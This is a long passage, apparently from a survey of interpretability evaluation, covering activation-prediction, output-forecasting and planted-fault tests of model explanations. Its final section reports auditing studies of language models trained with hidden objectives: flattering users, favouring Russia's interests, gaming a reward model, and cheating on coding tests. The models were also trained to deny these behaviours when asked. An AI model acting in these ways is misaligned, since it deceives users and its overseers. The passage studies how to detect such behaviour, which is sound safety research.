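Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading. There are a few reasons to be careful with this:

- Selectivity for a category isn't the same as being easy to describe. A unit that detects vertical edges responds to almost every category, so its selectivity is near 0, but "vertical edges" is a perfectly good description. Morcos and colleagues themselves warn that their results may not apply to units that are selective for features.
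- A unit that matters only for pugs can do a lot of damage to pugs and hardly affect the average over a thousand categories.
- Removing one unit at a time understates its importance if other units can make up for it. Morcos and colleagues found that networks which generalize well depend less on single units than networks that have memorized their training data.

So the study is good evidence that a strong preference for one category doesn't make a unit important, but little evidence about descriptions in general.

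In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) measured descriptions more directly by searching for the logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that best matched each unit and scoring the match by intersection over union. They also measured the whole network's accuracy on inputs where each unit was active.

A network that recognizes scenes in photographs tended to be more accurate when its easily described units were active, with a correlation of 0.31. A language network showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.60. Its task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

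Mu and Andreas attribute the reversal to the concepts that the formulas could use. The photographs had labels for objects, parts and colours, which are relevant to recognizing a scene. The sentence pairs only had labels for individual words, parts of speech and how much the two sentences overlapped, which are too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. One unit, for instance, made the network more likely to answer "contradiction" and was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't. A unit that fits such a simple formula probably implements a crude shortcut, and the network makes more mistakes when the unit is active.

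In the language network, the units with the most accurate descriptions were a sign of what the network does badly. Knowing this could be very useful, but someone who took high scores as evidence of a well-understood and competent network would draw the wrong conclusion. The study doesn't show that the units caused the mistakes, because Mu and Andreas didn't remove units for this comparison. The inputs that activate the shortcut units may just be harder.

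### Describing a feature by its effects

In language models, researchers can also describe what a unit or latent does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mostly on text about business and finance and, when active, makes words about war more likely. Neither fact explains much alone, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

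They compared three ways of producing a description. In each case, GPT-4o mini writes the description, but it sees different evidence:

- MaxAct uses the text that activates the feature most, which is the usual method.
- VocabProj uses the model's own weights. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its internal activations into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying the feature's direction by this matrix gives a list of the tokens that the feature should promote or suppress. This takes a single multiplication and no text at all.
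- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random pieces of text, then runs it again with the feature fixed at a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

They then gave every description an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers turn the feature up while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. A language model then has to pick which of the three sets of text matches the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

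The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. The latents come from SAEs trained on Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The units come from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

| Evidence for the description | Latents, input test | Latents, output test | Units, input test | Units, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
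| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three together | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

The strongest evidence comes from single units, where descriptions based on activating text passed the input test 86% of the time but did barely better than guessing on the output test. Someone could therefore know quite well what activates these units and have almost no idea how they affect the model's text.

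Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that, for every model and type of feature, MaxAct does better on inputs, while VocabProj and TokenChange do better on outputs. Their results mostly support this, but for residual-stream latents in Llama-3.1 8B, MaxAct scored 71.8% on the output test, well above VocabProj (64.2%) and about the same as TokenChange (72.0%). So a description of what activates a latent sometimes also shows what the latent does. Combining all three kinds of evidence clearly helped with Gemma's latents, but for Llama's units the combination did no better on outputs than VocabProj alone.

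The output test is also fairly noisy, and a low score doesn't always mean the description is wrong. Turning up one unit may change the text too little for anyone to recognize the effect.

The researchers read the input and output descriptions of 100 of Gemma's latents to see how they relate, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. One latent in this last group is active on words like "election" and "inauguration" and promotes words like "year" and "day", as in "election year". This latent also appears in their blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

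Other studies also suggest that what activates a latent and what it does are partly separate. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each latent separately on how well it captures patterns in the input and on its effect on the output, and latents rarely scored highly on both. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) reports only a weak association between interpretability and usefulness for steering.

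### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) raise a deeper problem than how to tell what a given unit or latent does. They argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, that studying activations one layer at a time may pick out the wrong features in the first place. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe patterns in the activations, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use.

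What activates a unit can differ from what the unit does, because activations also reflect patterns in the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and in all of its data the points (x, y) happen to lie on a complicated curve. If the network treats x and y as unrelated, the curve plays no part in its computations. But the curve will still appear in the activations, and a researcher could easily find it and think it important. The random networks that Heap and colleagues studied are an extreme case, since their latents had good scores even though the networks had learned nothing.

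The network may also use different units from the ones the researcher is explaining. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with two latents, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single latent for the combination, such as "blue square". Training penalizes using many latents at once, so an SAE with four latents will learn the four combinations. The explanation "blue squares" would then predict its latent's activation perfectly, and no activation-prediction test would show that later layers use colour and shape separately.

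A third example concerns the unused by-products of a computation. Suppose a layer has ten units that together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the weighted sum of them that gives x². The network uses none of the other nine independent directions in those units, but the activations alone don't show which direction it uses. In a real layer, tens of thousands of such computations might overlap. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect that many unused directions would look meaningful if researchers examined the text that activates them most, because each would still be related to some particular task.

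These thought experiments don't show how often real SAEs go wrong in this way. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed in the discussion under their post that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title says "may be". They also clarified that SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, for example, an SAE would need nine latents for the combinations but only six for the separate features, so the separate features would be the sparser option. They argue that the network doesn't necessarily use the sparser option, and that activations from a single layer can't show which one it uses.

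### Whether activation prediction is a necessary first step

Several people in the same discussion defended the study of activations. One said that a layer's activations are a very good place to start because they contain everything the model needs for its prediction. Another argued that knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" would be a great achievement, even without knowing whether it treats them as one feature or two. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the raw activations of the units also contain everything, and that the hard part is finding the model's own features in them, which requires information about what later layers do.

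A more practical suggestion was to find candidate features from activations and then check them by intervening. This seems sensible and would rule out the unused curve, but interventions can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues (2024) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing activations along a chosen direction can have exactly the expected effect on a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't normally use that direction, because the change can activate a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

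People can sometimes learn what a feature does without being able to say what activates it, so predicting activations isn't a necessary first step. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. They couldn't find a simple description of the text that activates it, and its explanation got a detection score of only 0.6. The latent is active when the next word is likely to be about reputation, so to predict its activations, someone would have to reproduce much of what the model does to choose its next word.

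Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed a score that doesn't involve predicting activations. They have the model write some text normally and some with the latent turned up, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the latent's description after the second text than after the first. They compare latents only at the same overall effect size, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in an obvious way. With this score, they found latents that the activation-based scores had missed.

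Researchers can also use a latent's effects to find text that activates it. Up to 29% of the latents in some of Gemma's SAEs are "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activates them, so the usual method has nothing to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used VocabProj and TokenChange to find which tokens 1,850 dead latents affect. Prompts based on those tokens activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in another part of the model. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that begins a text, so it isn't clear that the latents do anything on normal text.

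So predicting activations isn't a necessary first step, at least for learning what a feature does to the output. It isn't necessary for explaining a particular output either, because anyone with access to the network can run it and measure the activations. For the silver car that InceptionV1 labels "pug", a researcher can measure the dog-face unit's activation before intervening. They do need to know what activates the unit to predict which other cars are likely to get the same label.

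## Forecasting the model's outputs as a test

Someone who knows exactly what activates the dog-face unit may still be unable to predict what label InceptionV1 will give the silver car. An obvious alternative is to have people predict the label itself. Such tests came before the activation-prediction test, and they are closer to what most users of a model want to know. But people can also do well on them without understanding the model.

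### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that researchers mostly judged explanations on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". Among the experiments they suggested instead were two in which people simulate the model:

- In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input, and has to say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
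- In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an explanation, an input and the model's output, and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output that the experimenter has chosen.

For the photograph of the silver car, forward simulation means predicting that the model will label it "pug". Counterfactual simulation means saying what would have to change in the photograph for the model to label it "sports car". Doshi-Velez and Kim saw both as simplified substitutes for testing an explanation in real work, such as a doctor's diagnosis.

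Borowski and colleagues kept the format of forward simulation but had people predict the activation of a unit inside the model instead of the model's output. Prior knowledge helps much less with this task, because most people have no expectations about a hidden unit, and without references they score close to chance. A test of output forecasting needs a more careful baseline, because anyone can use prior knowledge to forecast "pug" for a photograph of a pug. But output forecasting doesn't require assuming that any particular unit matters.

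### Explanations of film reviews and incomes

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) was the first study to isolate how much explanations help people forecast a model's outputs. It tested 32 undergraduates on two small classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

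The forward test had four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples with the model's outputs.
2. The participant predicts the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

For the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal edited the inputs themselves and asked participants to predict the model's new output, because this is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. Participants saw the original input and output in both rounds of prediction, but saw an explanation of that output only in the second.

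In both tests, the model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so people could not rely on guessing the correct label. They also never saw explanations for the inputs whose outputs they had to predict. Otherwise, methods like LIME could give away the answer, because LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum and shows the output that the sum predicts.

The other methods were Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output; Prototype, which shows a similar known example; Decision Boundary, which shows edits that flip the output; and Composite, which combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

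| | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on incomes and Prototype on the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. With twenty comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked, so the evidence for these two is modest. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed gains large enough to matter.

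Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings on both datasets, but they raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. On the review data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This range is consistent with a small relationship, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people can tell which explanations will help them.

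One of their examples shows that an explanation can be accurate without helping people predict the model's output. The model gave a positive label to a sentence that began "A bittersweet film". Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and making two other changes turned the label negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted this. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the model almost always gives a positive label when the word is present. This implies nothing about a sentence without the word.

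### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger study of heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some participants also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the test.

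Colin and colleagues showed a control group heatmaps of whatever tends to catch the eye, computed without using the model. If these had helped too, the benefit of real heatmaps might have come from people paying more attention.

The study used three pairs of categories:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
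- **Leaves from two plant families.** Non-experts find these hard to tell apart.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** An otherwise accurate classifier often confused the two.

Averaging the three rounds gives these accuracies:

| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and the model's labels | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| The same, with irrelevant heatmaps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
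| The same, with the best of six kinds of real heatmap | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |

The husky and wolf result is good evidence that forecasting outputs can detect real understanding, because the researchers knew what rule the classifier used. A heatmap that highlights snow reveals the rule, and people who saw such heatmaps became much better at predicting the labels. Few studies of hidden units can make this check, since nobody knows in advance what the units respond to.

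None of the heatmaps helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image affects the model's output, but not which property of that part matters. If it highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. In line with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. But the three tasks differed in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

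A common automatic measure of heatmap quality didn't predict any of this. It is how much the model's output changes when the highlighted pixels are removed. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped people, the least helpful methods scored among the best on it.

### Crediting the internal explanation

An explanation's usefulness, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it, is people's accuracy on new inputs with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. This subtraction can give an internal explanation too much credit. Suppose three groups forecast the labels that InceptionV1 will give to the same new photographs. These numbers are hypothetical:

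| Group | What they see beforehand | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 70% |
| 2 | A description of the dog-face circuit | 78% |
| 3 | Twenty photographs with the model's labels | 80% |

By this measure, the circuit description improved people's predictions by 8 points. But the third group did slightly better without learning anything about the mechanism, so the difference between the first two groups isn't enough to show that knowing the mechanism helps people predict the model. The description may have helped only because it mentioned that the model sometimes labels cars as dogs, which people could also have learned from a few of the model's mistakes.

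A fourth group should see both the description and the twenty photographs. If they also score 80%, the description adds nothing to what people can learn from outputs. If they score 87%, the description adds seven points, and the researcher has a much better reason to credit it. Hase and Bansal's forward test and the study by Colin and colleagues were close to this design, because both baselines included examples of the model's outputs.

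### Language models' explanations of themselves

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to test language models' explanations of their own answers. Annotators decide what answer an explanation implies for a related question, leaving out questions for which it implies nothing. The score, called precision, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer. Precision doesn't include a comparison with people who predict the model's answers without an explanation.

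Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this comparison and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the circuit description above, this is 8/30, or about 27%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer about a similar case that differed in at most two details. The tested models' explanations of their own answers raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

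They also compared each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This control is well matched because both explanations contain general information about heart disease and support the same answer, so any remaining difference in how much they help is more likely to come from information about the particular model.

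In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, a choice that killed four men and saved four women. Its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that much of the benefit can come from information about the task. They had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their answer to a first question. For Llama-3-8B, the gains in accuracy depended heavily on the type of explanation:

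- the model's step-by-step reasoning: 24.0 points
- the sentence that most affected its answer: 16.9 points
- an explanation written after the answer: 3.2 points
- the word that most affected its answer: −0.3 points

But Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the *other* models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. In one case, a model's reasoning included the observation that the passage didn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The next question asked when that office was founded, so the predictor could tell that the model would decline to answer. Any model that had read the passage carefully might have declined too.

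### Forecasts from activations

None of these explanations drew on the model's internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help with forecasting. They first had Claude Opus look for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and run experiments to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the line contained the names "max" and "min". With the names changed to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

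The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs. A predictor, also a language model, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
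- an SAE, which lists its most active latents with a written description of each

The table shows each predictor's AUC on Gemma-3-27B, which is the probability that the predictor rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
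| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Results were similar for a second model, and changing the prompts or allowing more tool use didn't help.

The SAE result is directly relevant to activation prediction because detection and fuzzing both score descriptions of latents. Opus learned which latents were active and what their activity was supposed to mean, but this didn't improve its forecasts.

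The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a statement that the first caused the second. The language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the true claims. Sometimes the outputs were misleading. In one conversation, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a channel on Twitch, a video-streaming site, because it appeared elsewhere in the prompt as a default value. The descriptions of Gemma's activations were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor incorrectly forecast that changing the default would make no difference.

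Similar tools have helped in studies where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The word may stand out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor intervene on activations, because this would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies to reading activations, not to interpretability in general.

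Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, skipped explanations altogether. They trained a copy of a reasoning model to read one of the original model's responses and forecast two things: how likely the original is to repeat its answer, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change it. On Qwen3.5-2B, the rank correlations with what actually happened were:

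| | Repeating the answer | Removing parts of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The forecaster outputs numbers without reasons, so its success doesn't mean that anyone understands the original model better. In an experiment on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, including the reasoning barely improved the forecaster's predictions of the effect of removing parts of the prompt. The correlation was 0.714 when the forecaster was given only the prompt and the answer, and 0.723 when it was also given the reasoning. The reasoning helped much more in predicting whether the model would repeat its answer (0.568 with the reasoning and 0.316 without it).

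It is less clear whether a model has an advantage in forecasting itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model can generally be trained to explain its own computations better than a different model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data to forecast themselves and each other, and neither was better at forecasting itself. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data when the behaviour is this varied.

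### Applying the same standards to forecasting

A high forecasting score by itself is even weaker evidence of understanding a network's internals than a high activation-prediction score. Opus reached an AUC of 0.814 just by reading conversations. Someone could watch a model for a year and forecast its outputs very well without knowing that it has units. Only the improvement over a forecaster who has seen the same behaviour could reflect knowledge of the internals.

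But an explanation can be correct even if it doesn't improve forecasts. Someone who has correctly traced the dog-face circuit may forecast the model's labels for ordinary dog images no better than someone who has seen a thousand such images with their labels, because both already know how the model labels them.

Explanations can also leak the answer. Colin and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that encodes only the model's label. If people could see it during the test, they would forecast perfectly without learning anything about the model. Hiding explanations during the test solves this when the aim is to teach a general rule. It doesn't work for an explanation of a single answer, because people need to see the explanation when they predict a related answer. A better control in that case is another model's explanation of the same answer, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

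The hardest problem is rare failures. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a forecaster who never predicts a failure is right 99.99% of the time. A test with 1,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Karvonen and colleagues studied only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so their results don't show whether activations help people predict much rarer ones.

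One reply is to test people on unusual inputs, including enough failures that always predicting normal behaviour would score poorly. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes a test of this kind, using a model's internal representations of familiar data to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. This seems the fairest test of internal explanations, because past outputs should be least informative on unfamiliar data. When Levy and colleagues moved a forecaster to a dataset of logic puzzles it hadn't trained on, its correlation for repeated answers was only 0.005. The correlation rose to 0.438 after further training on the puzzles.

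In the hypothetical experiment, the researcher could add toy dogs, drawings of dogs, and cars photographed from odd angles. If accuracy on these fell from 80% to 60% in the group that saw twenty outputs, but only from 78% to 72% in the group with the circuit description, the description would deserve credit that a test on ordinary photographs would have missed. The researcher would still have to think of the unusual inputs, and Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.

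## Finding and explaining faults as a test

Researchers can train a fault into a model so that they know which inputs trigger it. They can then ask people who don't know to identify those inputs.

Suppose a researcher retrains InceptionV1 to label any photograph containing an umbrella "pug". One group of investigators gets an explanation of the network, such as feature visualizations of its units. A second group can only give the network photographs and read its labels. Both groups have to say what causes the mistake. If 60% of the first group name the umbrella, compared with 45% of the second, the explanation has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

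When researchers plant a fault in a network, they know what causes the resulting behaviour, so an explanation that points to something else, such as grass or dog collars, is wrong however convincing it looks. They also don't have to assume in advance which units matter. Activation-prediction tests have a known answer too, but it is the activation of a unit the researcher picked, which may have nothing to do with the network's mistakes.

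*Understanding AI from the Inside* turns the comparison between the two groups into a formula:

debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | without explanation)

This measure has the same form as the survey's measure for predictions, but it counts errors that people repair. Someone can find a fault without being able to remove it, and most studies of planted faults count only the faults people find. The survey has a separate task for finding faults, in which people say what caused an error and researchers record their accuracy and speed.

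### Planted triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran the planted-fault study that is easiest to compare with activation prediction, because it tested feature visualizations on people. They trained 12 triggers into a ResNet-50, four of each kind:

- A small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley face, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
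- A style applied to the whole photograph. Anything redrawn with the texture of elephant skin became "ice cream".
- An object that was already in the photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada".

Pasted pictures and styles worked at least 82% of the time, and the natural objects only 31% to 43%. The natural objects are probably the most realistic, though, since any classifier learns to associate forks with food.

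The study compared nine methods of making images that might reveal a trigger. Four were feature visualizations. The other five searched for something that would cause the wrong label when added to a photograph. Each method had its own group of 100 people, who saw ten of its images for each trigger, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

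The best single method got people to 49%. People who saw all nine sets of images did slightly better than any other group, but the difference wasn't significant. No method worked in general for the style triggers.

The 2017 visualization method showed no convincing sign of success at finding faults, although people had scored 82% with it in Borowski and colleagues' two-choice task. The networks and units were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are what we would expect if the two tests measure different things. Another feature visualization method, in which a small network draws the image, was among the best methods when applied to the output unit for the wrong label. So the 2017 method's failure doesn't rule out using feature visualization to find faults.

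Casper and colleagues also visualized units inside the network, which helped less than visualizing the output unit. They suggest that the network detects a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that visualizing several units mostly produces distractions. They take the result as a sign that it is hard to learn about a model's overall behaviour from a few of its units.

The way they chose the units may also have mattered. They ran ordinary photographs through the network, doubled one unit's activation at a time, and kept the ten units that most increased the score for the wrong label. A unit that responds only to smiley faces would have an activation near zero on almost all of these photographs, so doubling it would change very little. The procedure would therefore tend to pick units that detect real bullfrogs and miss the one responsible for the fault.

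The study compared people's scores with chance, not with the scores of a group that had no images. This can be misleading, since people in earlier tests got 60% on the occlusion task without any explanation. It is probably less of a problem here, because the researchers picked the wrong labels at random and nothing about a cicada suggests a fork.

More importantly, Casper and colleagues did not test natural exemplars. These can't show a trigger that isn't in the dataset, whereas a synthetic image can, at least in principle. Activation-prediction tests don't measure this advantage, because their query images are also photographs from the dataset. Casper and colleagues did test 16 kinds of heatmap on images that already contained a pasted trigger, but most struggled to mark the trigger's location better than a simple edge detector.

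Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report other researchers' results on the same network. One entry beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers without a list of options, which is much closer to real fault-finding. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All five entries found the spoon, and two found all four triggers.

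Both entries compared the faulty network with a normal one. One represented words as directions across many units and looked for words that affected a label in the faulty network but not in the normal one. This is good evidence that internal representations can help people find a fault. But someone looking for a natural fault usually has no copy of the model without the fault.

### Known and unknown spurious correlations

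A planted fault can also be a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that goes with a label but has no real connection to it. In the study by Colin and colleagues, heatmaps helped people discover that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background. Heatmaps therefore seem promising for finding such faults.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that people may not act on what a heatmap shows. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures in which birds always appeared against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and heatmaps correctly highlighted the background.

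They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's labels and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a model that relied on the background, the median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most testers noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Every tester saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models without them.

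Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations and warned only some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale. An effective explanation should lower the rating of the faulty model but not of the normal one.

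| What people saw | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(Concept scores measure how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects the label.)

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who hadn't been warned, since their median rating never fell below 3. Only people with both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. The conclusion seems slightly too harsh, because heatmaps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating by a point relative to the normal one, with or without a warning, and predictions alone didn't. These explanations made unwarned people doubt the faulty model, but not enough to reject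 it. The training images didn't help, because they made unwarned people equally doubtful about both models.

The same researchers tested the explanations without participants, on networks that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. One network had learned to rely on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. Heatmaps highlighted the tag if the X-ray contained one, but they also tended to highlight it for a normal network that ignored it. On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps showed no clear sign that anything was wrong. An investigator would therefore have to suspect the tag already and look at X-rays that had one. If the fault was a reliance on a slight blur in the background, the heatmaps did poorly at revealing it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

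Denain and Steinhardt (2022) found a similar limit in *Auditing Visualizations*, where they compared visualizations of normal models with those of models trained to behave abnormally. The visualizations differed when the abnormal behaviour was extreme, but often did not when it was subtle.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

With language models, researchers call this kind of test an auditing game. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model, the system that rates answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and teams found the objective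 by looking at which latents were active. So SAEs can be part of a successful investigation, but four teams are too few to measure how much one tool contributes.

People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how AI agents can investigate instead.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent of this kind to compare many tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. The behaviours include flattering every user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

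The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could chat with the target and use at most one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools didn't read the model's internals at all. They used another language model to write many varied prompts, and collected the target's responses:

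| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |

The five tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group that was easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about four points in two other groups. SAEs made little difference in any group.

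This could mean the tools revealed nothing useful, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigation. In one test, Haiku made its ten guesses from the tool's output alone. In the other, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent.

For example, some of the models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given test cases. The description of one active SAE latent mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A description like this can be accurate enough to predict the latent's activations without leading an investigator to the right hypothesis.

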